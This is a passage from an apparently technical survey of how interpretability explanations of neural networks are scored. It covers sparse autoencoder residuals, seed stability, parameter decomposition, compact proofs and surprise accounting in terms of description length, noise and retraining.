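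Counting the map's bits would reveal this. For addition modulo 113, a map that can assign any of 113 values to each of the 12,769 inputs can contain up to 87,000 bits. Naming the five frequencies of the network described earlier takes 22 bits. A score that leaves out the map rates the two explanations as equally simple.

Restricting the map, for instance to linear functions, removes much of this freedom. It also adds an assumption about how the network stores its variables, and if that assumption is wrong, the test can reject an algorithm the network does use.

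### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Paulo and Belrose found a 30% overlap between SAEs trained from different random seeds. This is low for a method meant to find a network's true features, but far above chance. Among 131,000 random directions in Llama 3 8B's 4,096-dimensional activation space, the one closest to a given latent would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with it.

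Korznikov and colleagues found a possible cause of the disagreement. One of their SAEs reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training (its final value was 0.86), while most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. If an SAE can remove most of its error without moving its directions far, there is little reason to expect two seeds to produce the same dictionary.

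Seeds also affect which SAE design looks best. Chanin trained four variants of one architecture from three seeds each. On several scores, including sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best for each seed. A researcher who trained each variant once could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better design. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction.

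Agreement between seeds can't replace a random-network test. A latent for the word "trainers" would probably recur in every SAE trained on the same random network, since every seed uses the same text. Seed agreement also can't reveal training-run overfit, because the SAEs are all trained on the same network.

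## Is the part that an explanation leaves out really noise?

If a model has captured all the structure in some data, the data's randomness deficiency is near zero, which means no pattern is left over. This suggests a test for any explanation of a network. We give a predictor everything the explanation provides and check whether the predictor can shorten the description of the residual by more bits than are needed to describe the predictor itself. If it can, the explanation has missed some structure.

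We have to limit what the predictor may use, because with the network's weights and the text it could recompute every activation and predict the residual exactly. For a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a natural limit is to give the predictor only the latents.

Even then, the test is very sensitive, because with enough data almost any regularity saves more bits than it takes to describe. For one layer of GPT-2 small, a linear map from the reconstruction to the residual takes about 8.8 million bits to describe. If the residual is roughly normally distributed and the map predicts only 0.01% of the residual's variance, it saves about 55 million bits over a billion tokens. The size and source of a pattern therefore matter more than whether one exists.

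Failing to find a pattern in the residual doesn't prove that it is noise, because we can only rule out the predictors we tried. Suppose the residual points in a random direction but is long in French text and short in English. A regression that predicts the residual itself will miss this pattern, but one that predicts its length will find it.

A residual can also be predictable without affecting the output, or affect the output without recurring in a retrained network. Suppose we explain the network that adds modulo 113 by saying only that it rotates points on circles. This leaves out the five frequencies it uses, which are predictable and essential to the output, but a retrained network would use different ones. A single figure for unexplained variance doesn't show which of these properties a residual has.

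### Predicting the error from the activations

Researchers often call the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct "dark matter". In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict both this residual and its length, using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from 300 passages, skipping the first 200 tokens of each because SAEs reconstruct those more easily. They fitted linear maps on 150,000 activations and tested them on the other 97,000.

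The maps predicted 70–95% of the variance in the residual's squared length. For the residual itself, the figure ranged from 15% to 72%, and it was lower for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the figures in this second range are averages of scores over coordinates with different variances, so they aren't necessarily shares of the total error.

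These maps took the whole activation as input, which contains the residual, so they could predict the residual even if it were pure noise. In the earlier example with ten signal directions and ninety noise directions, an explanation that captures only the signal leaves all the noise in the residual. A linear map can predict that residual perfectly by copying the ninety noise directions from the activation. The 15–72% therefore shows that SAEs miss large linear parts of the activations, but not that those parts have structure.

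The result for length is better evidence of structure. If the residual were independent, normally distributed noise with a constant spread, its squared length would have no linear relationship with the activation, because flipping the sign of the noise doesn't change its length. Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the length from the token, the length of the activation, the number of active latents and the network's loss. Beyond the first few layers, all of these predicted it less well than the full activation did. Larger SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

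Later studies found that residuals vary with the input in other ways. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike the training data often give larger reconstruction errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) used the residuals of an SAE on an image classifier to predict when the classifier would be wrong. The SAE left 26.2% of the variance unexplained, and the predictions had an AUROC of 0.726, where guessing would score 0.5. Residuals from principal component analysis, a simpler method that keeps the directions of greatest variance, were slightly larger but predicted the classifier's mistakes better, with an AUROC of 0.766.

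### What remains as SAEs grow

Engels and colleagues divided the residual into a part that a linear map from the activations can predict and a nonlinear part that it can't. The nonlinear part is still deterministic, because the activation and the SAE fully determine the residual. In the middle layers they studied, the linear part shrank as SAEs got wider, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same at a fixed L0. In other layers, the nonlinear part shrank somewhat.

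They also fitted a formula for how the unexplained variance in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B changes with SAE width. By this formula, an SAE with 16,000 latents leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained and one with a million leaves about 22%. No width would get below 18.6%, although this floor is an extrapolation.

Part of the floor could be noise in the activations. Shi and colleagues describe a control in which Leo Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on normally distributed random data. Doubling the width reduced the error by only about 3%, compared with about 16% for GPT-2's activations. SAEs clearly find something in the activations that random data lacks, but if the activations also had a component that resembled random data, it would produce much the same floor.

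To see whether the two parts of the residual differ, Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher for interpretability. The linear part therefore seems to contain more features that an SAE could learn, but the gap is small, and the comparison doesn't show how well the same SAE would do on pure noise.

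### Features too rare to learn

Engels and colleagues propose that the residual consists of features the SAE hasn't learned, a dense component that no small set of directions can represent, and errors the SAE introduces when it approximates the features it has learned. They suggest that the linear part of the residual comes mostly from the first two and the nonlinear part mostly from the third.

They checked this on artificial activations, which they made by adding noise to an SAE's reconstructions, where all the features are known. Some of the noise represented the dense component and some represented the introduced error. Their estimates of the two correlated with the corresponding noise at 0.98 and 0.90. When they built the artificial activations from random directions instead, the method failed even without noise. The proposed division therefore depends on the assumption that real activations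 resemble SAE reconstructions.

Features that an SAE fails to learn are still structure in the network. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show why an SAE would miss the rare ones. If each feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, an SAE with N latents does best by learning the N most common features. This account fits the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues with artificial features, in which most SAEs recovered few features beyond the most common ones.

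SAEs trained on specialised data give more direct evidence. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone. On that text, they left a smaller residual than general-purpose SAEs did, and a linear map could predict less of that residual. So some of what the general-purpose SAEs left out was structure that an SAE could learn.

### Curved and dense features

Other features don't fit the form SAEs assume. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents colours, temperatures, ages and days of the week along curves and surfaces. These shapes affect what the network does. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the network's output probabilities changed smoothly.

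Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs spread curves over many overlapping latents, much as they do with circles. A few latents that together span the space containing a curve could represent it efficiently, so spreading it over many uses up latents that could have represented something else.

Michaud and colleagues simulated an extreme case with one very common curved feature and many simple ones. The SAE could always reduce its error a little by adding latents to the curve, so it used about 97 million of its 100 million latents there and found only 3 million features. They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When points on their toy shapes also varied in distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping. If real features vary in the same way, curvature may waste few latents.

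Dense features are active on a large share of inputs, so a penalty on active latents discourages an SAE from learning them. Some SAE latents are dense anyway, and researchers had suspected that these were accidents of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and Stolfo (2025) removed the directions these latents represent from the activations and retrained the SAE. Few new dense latents appeared, which suggests that the originals reflected something in the activations. Some of them track a token's position or its part of speech. A residual that contains such features has structure, even if it looks like the normally distributed noise that Engels and colleagues describe.

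### Errors the SAE makes

Some errors come from the method, and one possible source is a poor encoder, which chooses the wrong latents or strengths. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents from the same dictionary. This cut the unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. If the nonlinear part is mostly the SAE's own error, the dictionary's directions are therefore a more likely cause than the encoder.

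*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) identified another source of misleading scores. In many networks, a few activations are enormous on certain tokens, so nearly all the variance lies along one direction. An SAE that reconstructs that direction well gets an excellent score, even if it reconstructs the other directions poorly.

| Network | Variance in the main direction | Unexplained overall | Unexplained outside that direction |
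|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 0.4% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33% |
| DINOv2-base (images) | 96.2% | 1.3% | 34% |

The main direction is real, and networks use it to control attention. But an SAE can rebuild it from many combinations of latents whose other effects cancel out, and each training run finds a different one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents that seemed most important had no match in a second SAE. Adding a penalty on the latents' strengths raised the share with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in error.

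Delisle and Tan then removed the main direction before training and added it back afterwards. This reduced the remaining error by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other language models they tested. Their standard SAEs had left 12–33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained, so in most of these models this artefact accounts for little of the unexplained variance.

A smaller residual doesn't always mean a better SAE. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compared trained SAEs with one built from the true features of artificial data. When the SAEs could use fewer latents at once than the data had active features, the trained SAEs left a smaller residual than the correct one because they mixed several features in each latent.

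### Does the error change what the network does?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2 small's activations with SAE reconstructions and compared the effect with that of random errors of the same size. Over two million tokens, the reconstructions changed the network's next-word probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence. SAEs seemed to be systematically leaving out something important.

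Much of the gap came from the choice of random errors. Gurnee's were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the comparison in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, using random errors with the same covariance as the activations. The effects were then generally similar, and nearly the same in layer 6, although results varied considerably in other layers.

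So SAE errors are about as harmful as typical variation of the same size, but they aren't harmless. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the residual back to the reconstruction, the network's loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

These are averages, and individual directions differ greatly. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) found that a network's outputs could be about 70 times as sensitive to some directions as to others. Shi and colleagues describe a direction that had the highest variance at one point in a network but, after the first token, had no measurable effect on the network's behavior. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for this direction, while one trained to preserve the network's outputs used two.

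Conversely, an explanation could reproduce over 90% of a representation's variance and still miss most of what drives the network's answer. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers isolated the part of a concept's representation most closely tied to the words the network might produce. This part typically contained only 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped in the same part of another concept's representation, that concept appeared among the network's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else.

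We also have to decide which effects on the output count as harm. The SAE in *ScopeSAE* (2026) had nearly twice the reconstruction error of a standard TopK SAE and changed the network's output probabilities about 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence. Yet the network predicted the next word better with the SAE's reconstructions than with its original activations. The paper argues that the SAE had removed parts of the activation that don't help prediction. Removing them may be useful, but if an explanation predicts text better than the network does, it still describes the network inaccurately.

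### Would the same error appear after retraining?

No published study appears to have retrained a language model and checked whether the SAE residuals recur. The closest evidence comes from retraining only the SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found a reproducible subspace for unstable latents. Its effective number of dimensions was 59–65% of the activation space, compared with about 80% for stable latents. But the SAEs learned these directions, so they are not part of the residual.

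Retraining the SAE with a different seed could still help identify artefacts. If part of the residual changes, the change comes from the SAE's training, because the network is the same. A part that doesn't change could come from the network or from a limitation all the SAEs share.

We couldn't directly compare residuals from separately trained networks, because each network can represent the same feature along a different direction, but we could compare which tokens have the largest errors. We would also need networks with random weights as a control, since unusual text might be hard for an SAE to reconstruct regardless of what the network has learned.

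## How can a whole mechanism be scored, and not only a set of features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computes them or what it does with them next. The weights determine both, so an explanation of a whole mechanism has to describe the weights, or at least the steps they carry out. Four proposals for scoring such explanations trade off the size of the explanation against what it leaves unexplained, but they differ in what they count and in how they treat the unexplained part.

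### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition treats a network's weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and splits it into components P₁ to P_C, which are lists of the same length that add up to θ. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that trains the components so that each is simple and the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

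They measure simplicity by rank. A weight matrix of rank 1 reads the activations along one direction and writes its output along another. A matrix of rank r is a sum of r such pieces. The description length for an input x is a sum over the components that x uses:

L(x) = Σ [log₂ C + α × rank(P_c)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to pick one component out of C, and α is the number of bits added for each unit of rank. Suppose there are 1,024 components, and two rank-1 pieces always act together. As separate components they take 20 + 2α bits, but as one component they take 10 + 2α, so merging them saves 10 bits. If the pieces sometimes act alone, the merged component still takes 10 + 2α bits when the network needs only one of them. For two equally common pieces and α = 1, merging saves bits overall if each piece acts with the other in more than a sixth of its uses. With α = 15,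 the threshold rises to three quarters.

The value of α sets how finely the method divides the network. As α grows, every component shrinks to rank 1. At α = 0, the best "explanation" is a single component that copies the whole network.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network stores 40 features in 10 dimensions, with one column of its weight matrix for each feature. The components matched these columns almost perfectly in direction (an average cosine similarity of 0.996) but were about 6% too short. Another network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, so each function is spread across several neurons that also help compute other functions. The method still found a component for each function, but some components also included part of a second function.

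### Components that only add up

A decomposition can score well by this formula and still be made up. Suppose someone separately trains networks P₁ to P_(C−1), each to do one part of the original network's job, and defines the last component as θ minus their sum. The components then add up to θ and each input needs only one component, but none of the components has anything to do with how the original network works.

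Braun and colleagues exclude this trick by counting components as unused only if we can remove them, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. The made-up components fail this test because leaving some of the others partly switched on ruins the output. As with SAEs, the number of bits doesn't exclude the useless explanation, so an extra requirement is needed.

No method can try every combination, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, try random ones. They train a function to predict how important each component is on each input, as a number g between 0 and 1. They then multiply the component by

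m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can end up at any strength from 0 to 1. Training penalizes changes in the network's output and also penalizes high values of g, so the function has to mark as many components as possible as unimportant. To save memory, the method works with rank-1 pieces of single matrices, which researchers can group afterwards.

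On the 40-feature network, the new components matched the columns in direction to three decimal places and in length to about 1%. On the 100-function network, the two methods gave different results. Both found 100 components in the weights leading into the neurons. In the weights leading out, the original method found about 100 components, while the new one found a single component of rank 50, which the network uses on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues blame the original result on a poor choice of how many components could be active at once, though they say they hadn't been sure beforehand which answer was right. Even in a toy network, a setting chosen by the researchers changed how much structure the method reported.

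### A small language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the random method from toy networks to small transformers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed all of a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, except its embeddings. Their version replaces some of the random strengths with adversarial ones. An optimizer adjusts the strengths of the unimportant components to damage the output as much as possible, and the decomposition is trained to withstand this.

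It also adds a penalty for components that many inputs use. A rounding error in such a component does damage on all those inputs, so we have to state its weights more precisely. If the damage grows with the square of the error, a component used n times needs an extra ½ log₂ n bits for each weight, which is the standard number of bits for a parameter in minimum description length (MDL).

The method could use up to 38,912 rank-1 components and used about 10,000, with an average of 205 active on each token. The 24 matrices it decomposed have a combined rank of up to 18,432, all of which counts toward the description length of a copy of the network on every token. By the formula above, the decomposition has a shorter description than the copy for any α greater than about 0.15.

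Such an explanation can describe a mechanism that spans several heads, whereas researchers have usually attributed attention to the previous token to a particular head. In this model's second layer, one component of the query weights and one of the key weights together produced most of the attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query component greatly reduced this attention, while removing any other query component had little effect.

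Both components are active on nearly every token. A participant in the forum discussion of *Interpreting language model parameters* expects the method to have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the network uses all of them on every token. This follows from the scoring rule, which does not reward separating parts that always work together.

The decomposition is far from a full account of the model. The original model's loss was 2.71. The decomposed model's loss was 2.72 with all components on and 2.94 with only the important ones on. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

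The adversarial test was harsher. After 20 steps of searching for damaging strengths, the KL divergence from the original outputs was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3, which is worse than giving every word in the vocabulary the same probability. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant components can still severely disrupt the model's outputs.

### When the adversary exploits noise

Bushnaq and colleagues don't want the decomposition to pass every such test, because a strong enough adversary can exploit noise. In a fixed network that packs many circuits into few neurons, this noise is the small, deterministic interference from each circuit the network isn't using.

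Suppose 100 unused circuits each shift a network's output up or down by 0.01, with no pattern to the signs. Together they typically shift it by about 0.1. An adversary who removes the 50 that subtract and keeps the 50 that add can shift it by 0.5. With 10,000 circuits, the adversary's shift would be about 50 times the typical one. We would still want to say that the network isn't using those circuits.

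Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same strengths on every input in a batch when they evaluate the decomposition. The adversary can then exploit a flaw that recurs across inputs, but it can't tune its choices to the interference on a single input. In practice, this defines noise as the effects of unused parts that are inconsistent across inputs. How much robustness to require is still an open question. They suggest testing the kinds of removal that someone would realistically make when studying or editing the model.

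### Did the method invent its parts?

Two comparisons with transcoders, the SAE-like models that predict a layer's output, suggest that the stricter test excludes some made-up structure. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components from half to four times that of their main run. The number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of active transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. If the method split one mechanism into many narrow copies, the copies it marked as unused would partly turn back on during the test and distort the output.

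The other comparison is between ways of inserting an explanation into the network. Researchers can replace every layer with its reconstruction and give each reconstruction either the original activations or the imperfect output of the reconstructions before it. Transcoders trained to preserve the final output when given the original activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 in that setting. The same kind of transcoder raised it by 2.9 to 3.5 when given the output of earlier reconstructions. The parameter decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting. The best transcoders did better than this in the setting they were trained for, but they had partly learned to cancel one another's errors, and testing in that setting alone would have favored them for this.

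Retraining the decomposition with new random seeds gave a less favourable result. Directions in one run had an average similarity of about 0.5 to their closest match in another, compared with 0.13 for untrained components and 0.81 for ordinary transcoders trained layer by layer. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many decompositions may be equally faithful, with no single correct set of mechanisms. If so, some of the detail in any one decomposition is arbitrary.

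They also doubt that they are minimizing the right quantity. The description length covers the weights used on an input, but we want to understand the computation, including how components interact inside the neurons. Even a few components could interact in complicated ways.

### Charging for interpretation

Neither rank nor the number of active components shows how hard a part is to understand. Gauderis and colleagues add a separate charge for this in their framework, compositional interpretability. They represent a network as a diagram of parts joined by wires, and the parts need not be its layers or neurons. The description length of an explanation is

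L = L_rep + L_int

where L_rep, the representation cost, is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and what each part computes. L_int, the interpretation cost, is the number of bits needed to translate the parts into terms that the reader understands. If the translation requires a complicated alignment map, the bits for the map belong here.

Gauderis and colleagues look for ways to redraw the diagram with simpler parts while keeping the same overall function. Their parsimony criterion accepts a new diagram only if

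decrease in L_rep ≥ increase in L_int.

If we treat the network that adds modulo 113 as a single part and describe it by its answers, we need a table of 12,769 entries, which takes about 87,000 bits. Anyone can read the table, so it needs little explanation. If we instead divide the network into parts that place numbers on circles, rotate them and score the candidates, we need only a few formulas and the 22 bits that name the frequencies. The reader then has to understand rotation, but explaining it takes far fewer than 87,000 bits, so the new diagram meets the criterion.

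Dividing a network into ever smaller parts doesn't always help, because each division adds wiring. Errors within the tolerance count as noise. Applying the tolerance to every part also excludes empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which is true of any part.

L_int is the hard term to measure because it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues propose minimizing L_rep and relying on a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi called the weak principle of explanatory optimism. It holds that people can understand most of an intelligent system's important behaviour, provided that the knowledge behind it is not too complex. The reasoning is that the regularities that let a network solve a task are often the ones people use to understand it, so compressing the network should bring out concepts we recognise.

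To guarantee this, they choose a code that gives shorter descriptions to parts they expect people to find easier to interpret, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. If the code ranks explanations in the same order as their true interpretation cost, any redrawing that lowers L_rep can't raise L_int, so it always meets the criterion. The proof is simple because the assumption nearly implies the conclusion. Mencattini and colleagues' analysis of SAEs provides some evidence against the assumption, since it showed that the sparsest and most accurate dictionary can mix several concepts in one latent.

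Compositional interpretability is a framework without experiments. Nobody has yet used it to rank competing explanations of a trained network. Nobody can use the criterion to settle a real dispute until someone measures interpretation cost.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues avoid judging how understandable an explanation is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they ask whether it helps to prove something about the network. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it, researchers turn an explanation E into a program V that takes the network's weights θ and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy:

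V(θ, E) ≤ accuracy of the network with weights θ.

An explanation is good if the guarantee is close to the true accuracy and the proof takes little computation.

Gross and colleagues tried this on one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers, a task they call Max-of-K. The simplest way to prove a lower bound on accuracy is to run the network on every possible input. This gives the tightest possible bound, but for four numbers from 0 to 63 it takes 64⁴ runs (about 16.8 million). At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work.

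An explanation can give something in between. Suppose the network attends most strongly to the largest number and copies it to the output. We can then check separately that larger numbers attract more attention and that the network copies whatever it attends to, without running every combination. If the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values, 64 values require on the order of 64³, or about 262,000, steps.

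Gross and colleagues compared proofs that used different amounts of understanding of a network's mechanism. They found preliminary evidence that understanding the mechanism shortens proofs, and that the tightness of the bound can be used to grade how faithful an explanation is. The Alignment Research Center, which supported the work, describes the trade-off in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the paper. Proofs that use more of the network's structure give tighter bounds for the same length, but even among proofs with the tightest bounds for their length, shorter ones have looser bounds.

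Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle compounding structureless errors. An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and a proof has to cover the case where every discrepancy does as much harm as possible. Suppose the correct answer leads by 0.5, and 100 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.01. If the signs have no pattern, the chance that these terms overturn the answer is less than one in a million. But a proof that uses only the size of each term has to allow for a total error of 1.0, so it can't guarantee the answer. In a deeper network, the errors from one step enter the next and loosen the bound further.

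Unlike a tolerance, this treatment of noise requires proof that something is negligible before it can be ignored. The Alignment Research Center points out that a lack of structure is very hard to prove. For example, mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but nobody has proved it. The center considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks in the long run.

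The experiments were also limited to networks without MLP blocks, and the researchers couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. They say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the network. The score has therefore mostly confirmed explanations they already had.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center instead assumes that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and calls the result a heuristic explanation. For the leftover terms above, we would assume that the signs are unrelated and estimate a typical error of 0.1 instead of a worst case of 1.0. If someone later found a pattern in the signs, we would revise the estimate. The center's heuristic explanation of the Max-of-K network gave estimates that were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

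To score these explanations, the center proposes surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts, in bits, the coincidences the explanation relies on. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be if we knew only the explanation.

The center's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its top and bottom halves both read the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

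| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE output is as surprising as the result of a coin toss and takes 1 bit, so 256 of them take 256 bits. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of its four possible input pairs, so once we know that the final gate is OR, each TRUE takes only log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. Specifying the gate takes 1 bit, because it could equally well have been AND.

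The NOT gates in the two halves are also related. At the 15 pairs of matching positions, they always differ in the first layer and are always the same in later layers. This makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. Stating the pattern takes 15 bits and saves 15.08 bits.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Stating this for seven pairs of gates takes 7 bits. Together, the two patterns imply that the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half. One of the two halves is therefore always TRUE, so no surprise is left.

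The totals behave like a structure function with a step. Adding the pattern of NOT gates lengthens the explanation by about as many bits as it removes in surprise, so a search that required a clear gain at every stage would have stopped before adding it. But the next 7 bits remove 91 bits of surprise, which is possible only because the explanation already includes that pattern.

Surprise accounting resembles a two-part code but would treat the circuit differently. If the data for a two-part code were just the 256 outputs, the shortest model would be "always TRUE", which doesn't describe the gates. In surprise accounting, this doesn't count as an explanation, because it restates the behaviour without deriving it from the circuit. An explanation has to identify features of the circuit that make the behaviour likely.

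The center also suggests a way to tell when to stop looking for a better explanation. The circuit's author chose its top half at random, then fixed the bottom half and the final gate to guarantee that the output is TRUE. In a random circuit of the same shape, the 23 features in the explanation would all occur with probability 2^−23. The surprise of the explanation thus matches the amount of design behind the behaviour, so we have no reason to expect a better explanation. In a neural network, training supplies the design, but the number of bits it supplies is much harder to count.

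The number of bits also depends on which alternatives we allow at the start. Naming the final gate takes 1 bit if it could only have been AND or OR, but would take 4 bits if it could have been any of the 16 functions of two inputs. The difference hardly matters in a circuit this small. Neural networks have no obvious list of alternatives, so two researchers could give the same explanation quite different scores.

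No one has yet shown that surprise accounting can rank explanations of a large network. According to *Low probability estimation*, the center's researchers have since moved to theory about simple networks with random weights. They conjecture that whenever we can estimate a quantity by sampling random inputs, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. This suggests a more practical way to score an explanation, by comparing the accuracy of its estimate with that of sampling. The difference could matter most for rare behaviour, since a one-in-a-million failure takes about a million samples to see once.

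### Copies and memorised tables

The table below compares how the four approaches treat leftovers and two explanations that should score badly: a copy of the network, and a lookup table that a researcher invents for a network that actually computes its answers.

| Approach | What it charges for | How it treats what is left over | Copy of the network | Invented lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
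| Parameter decomposition | Components used on each input, and their rank | Allows small effects from unused components | Pays for the full rank on every input, unless α is near zero | Short, but fails when unused entries are partly switched on |
| Compositional interpretability | Wiring, parts and interpretation | Ignores errors within the tolerance | No error, but a long description | Easy to read, but long |
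| Compact proofs | Length of the proof and looseness of the bound | Assumes the worst case | Tightest bound, longest proof | No shorter than checking every input |
| Surprise accounting | Bits in the explanation and bits left over | Assumes randomness until someone finds a pattern | No saving over having no explanation | Loses to any shorter explanation |

If the network has memorised its answers, a lookup table may be the right explanation. The Alignment Research Center accepts one if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. Parameter decomposition can also give a memorised fact its own component if the network doesn't need that component on other inputs. These scores can therefore be used to detect memorising by the researcher, while the network's own memorising counts as part of the mechanism.

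These methods treat accidents of training the same way, because each takes one network's weights as given. In the network that adds modulo 113, the components must sum to weights that use frequency 14. Under surprise accounting, as under MDL, naming all five frequencies takes far fewer bits than it saves.

Compact proofs let us check this directly. The program that produces the bound takes the weights as an input, so we can run the same program on a retrained network. If the program assumes frequency 14, it will give a poor bound for a network that doesn't use that frequency. A program that first reads the frequencies from the weights could still give a good bound.

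## What would a score have to report to separate structure from noise?

The scores for whole mechanisms and for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) each leave something out. The table lists the requirement for a score that follows from each idea in the earlier sections, and how close researchers have come to meeting it.

| Idea | What a score should give | Current scores |
|---|---|---|
| Structure function | The error at each level of complexity, as a curve | Compact proofs trade length against tightness. SAE researchers often vary L0, but L0 doesn't count bits. |
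| Sophistication | The simplest explanation within a stated tolerance, and a list of the predictors that found no pattern in its residual | No standard score does this. Engels and colleagues tested residuals in a separate study. |
| Minimum description length (MDL) | Dictionary, latent strengths and residual, all in bits | Fel and colleagues' code for blocks does this. Ayonrinde and colleagues' code leaves out the residual and treats the dictionary as free. |
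| Epiplexity | The computing budget of whoever uses the explanation | Compact proofs count computation. The usual SAE scores state no budget. |
| Null models | The same score for a case without the claimed structure | Sparse probing separates trained from random networks. Automatic interpretability mostly doesn't. |
| Retraining | Which details recur in other training runs | Studies of attention heads do this. Studies of SAEs usually retrain only the SAE. |

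No score meets all six requirements. A total in bits can include an explanation's complexity, its dictionary and its residual, but it can't replace a null model or retraining, because structure inherited from the text and accidents of one training run can both shorten a code.

### Precision as part of the result

Every row of the table also depends on how much error we allow, and Dmitry thinks researchers often neglect this choice. His koan is that we can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, which rules out two tempting ways to avoid choosing.

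One option is to explain the network exactly, including every source of noise Dmitry lists, from accidents in the training text to the network's approximation errors. He complains that some theoretical papers model one of these sources carefully but don't account for another that may be larger. His example is singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning that has an elegant formula for the noise from a finite sample. BERT has about 100 million weights and learned from about 3 billion words, so the limits of its architecture may matter more than which words were in the sample.

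The other approach is to explain whatever lowers the network's loss. Networks seem to need only part of their capacity for general rules. If a classifier of handwritten digits needs a tenth of its capacity for them, the rest can memorise confusing images, roughly one for each spare direction in the space of weights. Each memorised image lowers the training loss slightly, so an explanation would have to cover them all. Counting only what lowers the loss on fresh data excludes these memorised images, but it keeps borderline cases such as a quotation that fans have copied across the web. Researchers therefore have to say how general a behaviour must be before their explanation should cover it.

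Dmitry proposes repeating the experiment on degraded copies of the network. Suppose a researcher has found a circuit in a network with a loss of 3.0. The researcher makes a copy with a loss of 3.2 and looks for the same circuit there, then tries 3.5 and 4. The higher the loss at which the circuit still appears, the more general the finding probably is.

Networks often learn narrow habits before general ones, so using a checkpoint from earlier in training as the copy may preserve the wrong habits. Dmitry prefers to start from the trained weights and alternate training steps with random nudges, so that the weights move among nearby networks with the chosen loss. Roughly, the nudges destroy circuits that lower the loss too little for the number of bits needed to describe them. For example, a 1,000-bit rule that lowers the loss by 0.01 has a hundred times the effect per bit of a 100-bit memorised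 fact that lowers it by 0.00001, so the nudges destroy the fact first.

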